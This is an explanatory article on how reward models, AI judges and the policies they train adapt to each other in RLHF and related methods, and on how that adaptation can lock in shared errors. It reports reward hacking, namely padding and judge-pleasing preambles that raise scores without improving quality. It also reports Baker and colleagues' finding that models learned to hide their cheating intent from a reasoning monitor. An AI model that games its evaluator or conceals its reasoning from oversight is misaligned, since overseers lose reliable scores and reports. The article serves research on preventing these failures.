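# Evaluator–policy co-adaptation: how judges and the models they train can come to share the same errors

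## What does it mean for an evaluator and a policy to adapt to each other?

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict text. Then, in post-training, the model answers prompts, something called the evaluator scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the model in this later stage the policy, a word from reinforcement learning, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

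In evaluator–policy co-adaptation, an evaluator and a policy repeatedly change in response to each other. Training moves the policy towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. When developers find that the scores no longer match quality, they revise the evaluator, and training then moves the policy towards whatever the revised evaluator scores highly. Many papers call this process co-evolution.

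An evaluator can be a reward model, a judge or a verifier. A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with an added output that returns a single number, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. A judge is a language model that reads an output and grades it, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rates codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. A verifier is a program that checks an output mechanically, by running tests on code or by comparing a final answer with a known one. Training against a reward model that learned from human choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is called RLAIF when AI judgements replace the human ones, and RLVR, where the V stands for "verifiable", when the evaluator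 is a verifier.

Each of these evaluators leaves something out. A test suite covers only some of a program's requirements, and a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. A blind spot is a class of bad outputs that an evaluator accepts, and reward hacking is raising the score without doing the task better.

### From preferences to a training objective

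Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into predicted choices. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from an equivalent form in which each item has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The scores are the logarithms of these strengths. To train the reward model, developers adjust it until its predicted probabilities best fit the recorded choices.

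The formula allows for labellers who sometimes pick the worse answer by chance, but it has no term for labellers who are wrong in a consistent direction. If people regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the fitted score of confident wrong answers goes up, and more comparisons from the same people make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

With a reward model r in hand, the standard objective for the policy π is to maximise

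average r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy generates, and π₀ the model as it stood before this training, or another fixed reference. The first term rewards high scores. The second, the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), charges the policy for drifting from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes an output than the old one did. It is zero when the two are identical, its unit is the nat, and λ sets the price.

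The KL penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of labelled answers, and its scores are unreliable for answers far from those. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that KL divergence adds up every change in the output regardless of its direction, so a policy can take on a flattering tone with very little increase in KL divergence.

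### When the evaluator stays fixed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of what happens next. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score "gold". They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

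Gao and colleagues measured drift as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). Under best-of-n sampling, where the system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, it followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here α is roughly the early gain per unit of drift, and β is the rate at which exploitation reduces that gain. Larger proxies had smaller β. In this set-up, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It changed how far the policy drifted but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

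Later work has found the same curve in more settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Lambert, in course slides on RLHF, calls it the recurring shape of training runs, in which the run looks healthy and the training reward climbs, but the downstream evaluations peak and then decline. The decline is not inevitable. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks every pair correctly, so no amount of optimisation against it does harm. Whether optimisation does harm depends on whether it can reach answers that the evaluator misranks.

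How far a policy can safely drift also depends on how many labels the evaluator learned from, but extra labels add little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By their account, the budget should grow only with that logarithm, so ten times as many labels allow about 2.3 nats of extra drift. However, all of those comparisons were between answers from the starting model, and the theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. The result therefore applies to labels that developers collect once, in advance. It doesn't show how much more a label helps when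 it is for an answer the trained policy has just produced, as it is when developers retrain the evaluator.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose, as Gao and colleagues do, that the longer of two answers in a reward model's training data was usually the better one. The model has learned to give longer answers higher scores.

1. *An exploit appears.* Training samples several answers to each prompt and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Padded answers score well, so padding spreads. Nothing in the policy has to represent the evaluator's flaw for this to happen; keeping what scores well is enough.
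2. *The exploit comes to light.* A developer may read some answers and notice the padding. Or the developers may draw a routine sample of the current policy's outputs, in which padding is now common because training has made it common. The routine sample needs nobody to suspect anything.
3. *Someone or something labels the new outputs.* A padded answer and a concise one go to a labeller, who picks the better. The labeller may be a person, a stronger AI judge, a test that runs, or the policy itself in the role of judge.
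4. *The developers retrain the evaluator* on the new comparisons, often together with the old ones. The score of padding drops.
5. *The policy trains again*, now against the new scores. Padding no longer pays. If the new evaluator overrates something else, such as a confident tone, that pays instead, and the loop is back at its start.

The labels from step 3 determine which errors the loop can correct. A labeller who sees that the padding adds nothing provides information that the old reward model lacked, but one who also likes long answers reinforces the old error with new data, and the later steps still run normally.

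Wahi describes a contract-review system whose reference labels came from human reviewers. A fault in the software that loaded the labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from its metadata, even where the reviewer had commented that it was not compliant. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled compliant. The reviewing agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. An automatic optimiser, which rewrote the agent's instructions to improve its marks, then deleted the tax rules. The judge had applied the label correctly, and retraining it on such labels would have taught it to agree with them.

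### Selection, adaptation and co-adaptation

A policy can exploit an evaluator without the evaluator adapting in return, and much of the evidence that people cite for co-adaptation is about something simpler. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates three processes by what changes and what stays fixed.

In selection against a fixed scorer, the policy generates candidates and the system returns the one the scorer ranks highest. Neither the policy nor the scorer learns anything. Wahi works through a toy case with five possible outputs. One is nearly worthless, with a true value of 0.10, but it gets the top score, and the policy produces it once in 200 draws. A single draw has an average true value of 0.31. Selecting the highest-scored of eight draws raises the average to 0.68, because the scorer is right about most of the outputs. With thousands of draws,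 the nearly worthless output is almost sure to be among the candidates and is selected whenever it appears, so the average falls to 0.10. Checking the scorer on a few dozen ordinary outputs would probably have missed the flaw.

When a policy adapts repeatedly to a fixed scorer, its exploits also persist. Each round changes the policy's weights or instructions, so an exploit, once found, carries over to every later input. Wahi gives an example from his own production system, in which an agent read contract clauses, decided whether each broke a policy, and explained why. A judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a set preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

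This is one author's report on his own system. His pass rates come from single runs, his test suites hold between 9 and 100 cases, and the later paper only repeats the figure from the earlier one. Wahi also says elsewhere in the same report that this type of judge failed correct explanations because an expected phrase was missing, so some of the rise might come from sound explanations getting proper credit. Precision in finding defects cannot show whether this happened, because it measures whether the agent flagged the right clauses, not whether its reasons were good. The case is still clear evidence that a score can more than triple while the skill that matters most to the user does not improve.

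Co-adaptation begins when the evaluator also changes in response to what the policy has done. If Wahi had rewritten the judge to ignore the preamble and then run the optimiser again, that would have been one round of co-adaptation. Revising the judge prompt and the task prompt is enough, without changing any weights.

Repairing an evaluator is itself optimisation against a measure, and it can go wrong in the same ways. In a separate loop, Wahi had a model rewrite the prompt of his code-quality judge to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software then could not read the judge's replies and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. A flat 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's own ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system promoted the placeholder. In another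 attempt, the judge agreed exactly with the reference on 80% of the ratings in the 15 directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% across all 54 directories. The reference ratings for 39 of the 54 came from a model that Wahi had calibrated on the human ratings.

Distinguishing these processes has practical uses. A cap on the number of candidates limits how far selection can drift from the policy that currently generates them, but that policy may itself have changed. Scores from a fixed evaluator are at least comparable over time. Once the evaluator changes too, a pass rate of 70% under the old judge can't be compared directly with 80% under the new one, and only a check against something outside the loop can show whether the policy improved.

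### A danger and a remedy under nearly the same name

The term "evaluator–policy co-adaptation" comes from the survey by Wang and colleagues, whose Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes reward hacking to three forces acting together. The first, objective compression, is the loss of information when a rich human aim is reduced to a score. The evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may be rated equally. The second, optimisation amplification, is the pressure of training, which pushes the policy towards behaviours where the score and the aim diverge, because high scores are easier to get there. The third, co-adaptation, is the continuing adjustment of policy and evaluator to each other, which Wang and colleagues argue often stabilises blind spots instead of removing them.

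The survey uses the hypothesis to organise other people's findings and does not test it with an experiment of its own. It also overstates its case by calling reward hacking inevitable. As Wahi observes, a single number can rank outputs perfectly well for a particular task; reward hacking requires both a loss of relevant information and an optimiser able to exploit that loss. Of the three forces, co-adaptation has the least direct support. One of the survey's clearest examples is work by Baker and colleagues on a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training signal, models learned to keep cheating and leave their intent out of the reasoning. This shows a policy adapting to a fix in its evaluation, which is central to co-adaptation, but it does not show two systems adjusting to each other over many rounds.

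Two sections later the same survey recommends "evaluator–policy co-evolution" as a cure. It argues that developers should update the evaluator and the policy together, because a fixed evaluator goes out of date as the policy moves away from the data the evaluator learned from. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) had already used "co-adapting" for this kind of cure, though its method is mechanically the same loop that the survey warns about. The method first trains the policy on the preferences of a fixed reward model. It then holds the policy fixed and updates the reward model, using feedback from the policy's own changes, so that the reward model can still tell the new answers apart.

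Both descriptions can be right, because evaluators make two kinds of errors. Some errors come from gaps in the training data. For example, a reward model that has never been trained on 2,000-word answers to simple questions scores them by extrapolation, while any labeller who saw one would mark it down. Retraining the evaluator on current outputs removes these errors, whereas a fixed evaluator keeps them. Other errors are in the labels. If the labeller shares the evaluator's mistake, or if the labels come from the evaluator or the policy, retraining copies the mistake into the new evaluator, which continues to reward the policy for it. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a loop without external grounding can collapse into shared shortcuts, and they treat human preference data from outside the loop as a precondition.

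Labels from outside can also fail to match what people want. Gao and colleagues treated their gold model as correct by definition, so their curve shows only the mismatch between a proxy and its labels. They name the possible mismatch between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people who judged the hand were independent of both the policy and the reward model, but more comparisons from the same people, watching from the same angle, would probably have kept rewarding the false grasp.

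## Does retraining the evaluator with fresh outside labels stop the exploitation?

In experiments, retraining the evaluator on new labels from outside the evaluator–policy pair removes most of the exploitation, but rarely all of it. The result depends heavily on what the developers carry over from one round to the next.

The case for fresh labels is that the old ones cover less and less of what the policy writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) formalizes this problem. After the first policy update, the standard method's estimate of the reward model is inconsistent, meaning that it need not approach the right value however many labels of the old kind the developers add. The proposed remedy needs no new labels and instead gives more weight to the old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. But reweighting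 can only use answers that are already labelled. If the starting policy almost never invented a citation, reweighting its answers will teach the reward model little about what people think of invented citations.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new labels through a method called iterated online RLHF. Roughly every week, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its best current policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and retrained the reward model and the policy. It deployed several snapshots of the policy at once to keep the answers varied. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, but the first comparison was uneven because the online model had about 20% more data and better training settings. In a second comparison, between two further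 runs, crowdworkers again preferred the policy whose data included the online rounds.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described two rounds of the loop with agents that people asked to build towers in a simulated world. The first round used 55,000 episodes with human feedback, and the second added new ones. The paper left open how performance depends on the amount of data.

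### Four rounds with a stand-in for people

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tracked overoptimisation over several rounds of RLHF. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models under test had 70 million or 160 million.

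In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these choices, always starting from the same base model. They then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a light KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

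In the most reliable configuration, the gap between the two scores narrowed with each round. In round one, the gold score fell steeply once the policy had drifted about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By round four, it stayed positive at the same distance, however Wolf and colleagues combined the preference data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every configuration still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

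Developers can train each new reward model on only the latest preference comparisons, on all comparisons collected so far, or on a sample from all rounds that is no larger than one round. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, using all the comparisons worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats of drift. By round four, this full set was four times as large as the alternatives, and they attribute its advantage to its size. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone, so old comparisons seem to help mainly by making the dataset larger. Including each instruction exactly once in the sample made little difference.

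The effect of freshness is clearest in the runs that used only the latest comparisons. In these runs, the fourth reward model learned from the same number of comparisons as the first, and the policy restarted from the same place. The answers came from a later policy, and that was enough to prevent the collapse seen in round one. However, Wolf and colleagues were short of computing time and ran only this configuration with four seeds instead of eight. A useful control would be a single round with 4,000 labels on the starting policy's answers, to show how much of the pooled result developers could get by labelling more in advance.

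Developers can also keep the old reward models and combine them with the new one instead of pooling data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores brought no significant gain over using the latest model alone, and averaging the weights made a difference only at moderate drift. One likely reason is that each old model learned from an earlier policy's answers, so it must partly extrapolate when scoring the current policy's answers. With the larger reward models, averaging scores and taking the minimum both improved a lot and came close to pooled data by round four. These two methods take more compute to run because every model must score every answer.

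**The policy's starting point.** The policy can restart each round from the original model, continue from where the last round ended, or start from a point in between. For the point in between, Wolf and colleagues interpolated the weights:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous result,

where η = 1 means simply continuing. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued began each round already far from the original, and in the second round they overoptimised again. They did not recover, even though the reward model had been learning from newer answers. Their outputs had lost variety, which leaves reinforcement learning little to select from, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Interpolation improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting, and it could not rescue the seeds that had overoptimised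 badly. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might match restarting after more rounds.

Repairing the evaluator does not automatically repair a policy that has already exploited it. Restarting the policy from the original model each round avoids this problem by discarding everything the policy learned in earlier rounds, good and bad, but it also limits the policy's improvement to what one training run can achieve. In this setup, which is the most reliable, only the evaluator builds on earlier rounds, so the adaptation is less mutual than the term "co-adaptation" suggests.

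### What the gold score can and cannot reveal

An average can hide scoring errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones optimisation favours. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. In every round the discrepancy rose again once the policy had drifted far, and it rose fastest in the first round. Later reward models stayed reliable as the policy drifted further, but each one's scores eventually diverged from the gold model's.

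The MMD compares the overall distributions of the two models' scores, not their scores for each answer, so it can be low even when the models disagree about which answers are good. In the runs that used only the latest comparisons, the MMD stayed low throughout the fourth round, but gold scores were worse than in the runs that used pooled data.

It is uncertain whether the loop would settle if it ran longer. Wolf and colleagues connect it to performative prediction, the theory of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. A reward model is "performatively stable" if developers can optimise a policy against it, retrain it on that policy's outputs, and get the same reward model back. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge quickly to a stable reward model if the training loss has the right mathematical shape and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes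 in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates the second condition, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different answer the best one, and the policy's outputs then change greatly.

The larger limitation, which Gao and colleagues' experiment shared, is that the gold model's scores are treated as the truth. If the gold model overrates some kind of answer, retraining teaches the reward model to do the same, both scores go up, and none of the experiment's measurements could reveal the mistake. The gold model is itself a reward model, so at 200 nats of drift some of its scores may be extrapolations, which the experiment still counts as correct. The results are good evidence that retraining brings a small evaluator closer to its labeller, but loops that label themselves have no separate labeller.

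Retraining the reward model on fresh labels may not stop the exploitation, even when every label is correct. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) built a small simulation in which the policy picks points in a ten-dimensional space, where the true value has a single sharp peak. The reward model, a small neural network, kept training on the exact true values of the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved towards the peak, then drifted away as it exploited the network's remaining errors.

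Gauthier and colleagues varied the size of the network and found that this failure was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true values, and that a larger network could help considerably. A plausible explanation is that a network that is too small can correct its scores in one region only by distorting them in another, so each batch of correct labels moves the error instead of removing it. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that the 160-million-parameter reward models consistently beat the 70-million-parameter ones.

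### Retraining at every step with a rule check

For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can supply the outside labels, and the evaluator can change at every training step instead of once per round. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model that takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

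Hong and colleagues could have used the checking program, Math-Verify, as the only evaluator, but its acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections. On a test set of 549 correct and 549 wrong solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct. It rejected the other 204 correct solutions, mostly because it cannot reliably extract answers from unusual formats, and these made up 28% of its rejections. They therefore had the reward model score the policy and used Math-Verify to correct the reward model.

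1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem. The reward model scores them, and the policy trains on how each score compares with the average of the group.
2. The checker compares the solutions with the reference answer. One of those it accepts, picked at random, becomes the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites the positive example so that the reasoning ends in a wrong answer. If the checker still accepts the result, the assistant tries again. The rewritten solution becomes the negative example.
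4. The reward model trains to score the positive example above the negative one, with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for human preferences. If a problem yields no valid pair, the reward model skips it.

The labels still come from outside the loop because the reference answer and the checker decide what counts as right or wrong. The assistant, which was the same model that the policy started from, only proposes text. Step 3 is still a weak point because it relies on the checker rejecting an answer, and the checker's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. If the assistant changed only the format of the answer and not its value, a correct solution could be labeled as a negative example. This is probably less common than the 28% figure suggests, since the assistant is instructed to make the answer wrong.

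When Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a fixed reward model, its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of mathematics problems, fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while the reward rose to nearly its maximum of 1. Their table of final results lists 29.7% accuracy at the end of this run, compared with 54.6% before any reinforcement learning. When they trained the reward model alongside the policy, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with 20.7% accuracy using the fixed reward model and 34.9% using joint training.

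The gain over the checker alone was much smaller, about half a percentage point. On average over five benchmarks, the Qwen model scored 58.02% with joint training and 57.48% when the checker supplied the reward directly. The Llama model scored 42.69% and 42.19%, respectively. Joint training prevented the collapse that came with a learned reward, but a developer who already had the reference answers and the checker could have avoided the collapse by using the checker alone. Adding a learned reward may be more useful on tasks where the checker misses even more correct solutions.

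Hong and colleagues also tested the reward model on solutions unrelated to the current policy. Its accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout joint training, fluctuating by less than half a point. The fixed reward model, which the policy had exploited thoroughly, scored 89.4% on the same kind of test. Ordinary benchmark accuracy therefore barely indicated whether a policy could exploit the evaluator.

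It is less clear how the updates prevented exploitation. Hong and colleagues explain that the reward model adjusts its boundary between right and wrong as the policy changes. But the negative examples are corrupted copies of correct solutions, so a trick the policy has found for earning a high reward without a correct answer may never appear in a training pair. Perhaps continual training on the policy's current correct solutions is enough to lower the relative score of everything else. Using the policy's own high-scoring failures as negatives would help settle this. So would comparing update schedules, since the system changed both the labels and how often the reward model learned from them.

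### Rewarding a policy for being easy to evaluate

In *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025) trained policies to play simple video games and control simulated robots, rewarding each policy partly for being easy to evaluate.

Their evaluator has a different job from a reward model. The environment supplies the reward, and the evaluator predicts how much of it the policy will collect in total from a given starting point. To make the prediction, it looks at the policy's results in a few short test scenarios, much as an examiner judges a driver from a short drive. The policy maximises

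J(π) − β · average of (V(s) − V̂(s))²,

where J(π) is the average total reward that policy π collects, V(s) is what it really collects on average from starting point s, V̂(s) is the evaluator's prediction, and β sets the price of a wrong prediction.

A policy is therefore easy to evaluate when its score matches the evaluator's prediction. An ordinary policy gains whenever its reward model overrates an output, but here the policy is only penalized for an overestimate. It is also penalized for an underestimate. If the evaluator predicts 90 points, a policy that scores 100 is penalized as much as one that scores 80. This discourages the policy from adopting a better strategy when the evaluator fails to predict the higher score.

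Deshmukh and colleagues prove that with a frozen evaluator, raising β, the weight of the penalty on prediction error, can never increase the reward that the best policy collects. Let π₁ be the best policy at one value of β and π₂ the best at a higher value. The prediction error of π₂ cannot be larger than that of π₁, because a higher β penalizes errors more. If π₂ also collected more reward, it would have beaten π₁ at the lower β too, which contradicts the choice of π₁. Any gain in predictability from raising β therefore comes with a loss of reward.

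The experimental results were consistent with the proof. Deshmukh and colleagues trained an evaluator on all the policies from an ordinary training run, froze it, and trained new policies under it in three games, with 20 seeds each. As β rose, both the prediction errors and the rewards fell. Because the evaluator was frozen, the policies could lower the error only by moving towards behaviour it already predicted well. When the evaluator kept learning alongside the policy, rewards stayed close to those of ordinary training and the errors generally remained low.

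On three simulated robots, policies trained this way collected between 99.9% and 105% of the reward of ordinary policies. On two of the robots, the evaluator's predictions were also more accurate than those of standard methods applied to ordinary policies. On the third, one standard method had a slightly smaller error, a difference well within the noise. The approach also worked when the test scenarios differed from the real task. In a navigation task, the evaluator's only data on the policy came from an open field, where each step was twice as long, but it still predicted the policy's results among obstacles better than the standard methods did.

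These are control tasks with a measurable reward, and the evaluator was trained throughout on the rewards the policies actually collected. A language model that writes essays or legal advice has no measured reward for most of its outputs. If developers replaced V(s) with an AI judge's score, the penalty would measure only whether the evaluator's score matched the judge's, and the policy could bring it to zero with bad answers that both score as good.

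## Why can the two settle on the same errors?

Training stops changing the policy once the policy produces what the evaluator scores highest, and retraining stops changing the evaluator once it fits its labels on those outputs. The loop settles when both conditions hold, and neither depends on whether the outputs are correct.

An evaluator and the policy it trains can settle on the same errors for four reasons. The evaluator's training labels may contain the errors. The evaluator may get labels only for outputs that the policy still produces. The two may share weights or training data, and so make the same mistakes. Or the evaluator may later be trained on its own verdicts. Real systems often combine several of these causes, but the remedies differ, and the evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

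### When the labels contain the error

In an invented example, a policy gives three kinds of answer: correct ones (A), wrong ones with a flaw that labellers see (B), and wrong ones with a flaw that labellers miss (C). Their starting shares are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first judge scores them 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, so it slightly overrates both kinds of wrong answer. The labellers accept them at rates of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.85. They reject some correct answers, perhaps because those are hard to follow, and find the C answers slightly more convincing.

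Each round of training multiplies every share by exp(score / 0.05) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. This update exactly solves the standard training objective with λ = 0.05 if the KL penalty measures drift from the previous round's policy. After round 1, the developers retrain the judge until its scores equal the labellers' acceptance rates.

| | Correct (A) | Visible flaw (B) | Missed flaw (C) | Share labellers would accept |
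|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Round 1, first judge | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Round 2, retrained judge | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Round 3 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Round 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Retraining the judge lowers B's score from 0.90 to 0.20, and one round of training then nearly eliminates B. C remains because the labellers like it. From round 2 on, the judge predicts the labellers perfectly, so retraining it again doesn't change it, and the policy keeps moving towards C. A developer who watched only the labellers' acceptance rate would see a bad first round followed by a full recovery.

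The labellers' preference for C over A is small, at 0.05, but it compounds, dividing the ratio of A to C by e (about 2.7) in every round. A preference of 0.01 would produce the same result in about five times as many rounds. If the labellers accepted A and C equally often, the ratio would stop changing once the developers had retrained the judge, and A would stay at 0.52. So if labellers merely fail to notice a flaw, the flawed answers don't become more common. They take over only if labellers also find them more attractive, for instance because a wrong answer can be simpler or sound more confident than the right one.

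Restarting the policy from its initial shares in each round also holds A at 0.52, even though the labellers still prefer C, because the policy never gets more than one round of training towards C. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting was the most robust choice. But restarting only limits the damage, since the restarted policy gives wrong answers 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the untrained policy.

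The robotic hand's false grasp and the mislabelled clauses in Wahi's contract-review system show that labels can contain errors of this kind. Wang and colleagues add that an authoritative tone or neat formatting can consistently win human approval. They call such traits "survivor features" because the traits survive when a rich human aim is reduced to a single score.

### When the policy stops producing the evidence

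Even when every label is correct, the training loop can preserve the evaluator's errors about outputs that nobody labels any more. Developers usually label what the current policy writes, and an evaluator can judge all of those outputs correctly while misjudging all others.

Whether such an error lasts depends on its direction. If the evaluator overrates a kind of output, as with padding, that output becomes common and honest labels bring its score down. If the evaluator underrates a kind of output, training moves the policy away from it, so no new labels correct the low score. Suppose the policy in the invented example also gave a few correct answers in an unusual format, and the judge scored them 0.10. One round of training would cut the ratio of these answers to ordinary correct ones to less than a millionth of what it was. The labellers would never see another such answer, although they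 might have accepted every one.

Fresh labels on current outputs are therefore better at correcting an evaluator's scores when they are too high than when they are too low. Evaluators do score too low, as when Math-Verify rejected correct solutions in unusual formats.

Missing evidence also makes late repairs harder. If the loop in the table continued, correct answers would make up about 0.1% of the policy's output by round 8. Suppose better labellers then took over and accepted C only 20% of the time. Under the formula, A would recover in a single round, because the formula multiplies any share, however small. But real training can reinforce only the answers it samples. If it draws 16 answers to a question, there is only about a 1.6% chance that any of them is correct. Otherwise, it has no correct answer to reinforce. The same labellers would not have had this problem in round 2. The policies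 that Wolf and colleagues did not restart got stuck in a similar way.

### When policy and evaluator share weights or training data

Developers often build the evaluator from the same base model as the policy, or from one trained on much the same text. The two may then be wrong about the same things.

How much this matters probably depends on the kind of mistake. If a policy drops a minus sign, a second copy of the same model that reworks the calculation will often catch the error, since the same slip is unlikely to happen twice. But if the model learned a false claim about a drug from its training text, a second copy will tend to repeat the claim when it writes and accept it when it grades, so sampling more verdicts from that copy will not help.

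Of the four causes, this one has the weakest direct evidence. Wang and colleagues write that AI feedback inherits the blind spots and linguistic biases of the model that gives it, but they do not test this claim. A proper test would vary only the shared weights. Researchers could train two equally accurate evaluators on the same labels, one from the policy's own base model and one from an unrelated model, then optimise a policy against each and compare which errors survive. Counting how often different judges miss the same errors is not enough by itself, because some questions are hard for every model.

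Shared weights also don't make an error permanent on their own. Outside labels that cover the outputs in question can teach the evaluator to reject an error it initially shared with the policy, just as they removed B. Sharing matters where labels are missing, because the evaluator then relies on what it learned before, which the policy also learned. Sharing also matters when the labeller is an AI model related to the policy, because more of the policy's errors may then be of type C.

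### When the evaluator's verdicts become its labels

Some loops have no separate labeller. In the invented example, suppose the developers retrain the judge on its own acceptance rates. Its scores stay at 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85. B grows to 0.84 after round 2 and 0.98 after round 4, whereas the labellers eliminated it in one round.

Pairwise labels can make the problem worse by exaggerating a small preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if B's score is 0.10 higher than A's, B should win only 52.5% of the time. But if the judge labels each pair by picking the answer with the higher score, B wins every time in the new data. A wider gap between the scores always fits these data better, so training keeps widening it until the judge is nearly certain that B is better, even though it has received no new information.

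The clearest theoretical result of this kind concerns majority voting. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the system samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. The majority vote serves as the evaluator, and the policy being trained produces all the votes. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, argue that this reward drives the policy to its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Their proof goes roughly as follows.

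1. Let p be the probability of the policy's most likely answer, and assume that this answer always wins the vote. It earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, so the average reward is p.
2. Training follows the gradient of the average reward. A small step raises log p by about η · p · g, where η is the learning rate and g is the squared length of the gradient of log p. The other answers drop out of the sum because their reward is zero.
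3. None of these three factors is negative, so log p never falls. It cannot rise above 0 either, so it must converge.
4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit is 0, which means p = 1.

A rising sequence can converge below its upper bound, so the last step needs a further argument. The proof assumes that each possible answer has its own adjustable number, which makes g at least (1 − p)². The steps therefore cannot shrink to nothing while p is still below 1, so p converges to 1. None of this depends on which answer is correct, so the policy becomes reliably right on a question if the most likely answer is right, and reliably wrong otherwise.

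The assumptions simplify real training in three ways. A real model shares its weights across questions, so training on one question changes the answers to others. In a small sample, the second most likely answer sometimes wins the vote, so when two answers are nearly tied, chance early in training may decide the outcome. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty. If the penalty is included and the same answer always wins, the odds of that answer end at exp(1/λ) times their starting value. For λ = 0.5, an answer that starts at 40% stops at about 83%. The penalty therefore limits how far the answer's probability rises but doesn't reverse the rise. In Zhang and colleagues' own training, its initial weight was only 0.0001, far too small to have much effect.

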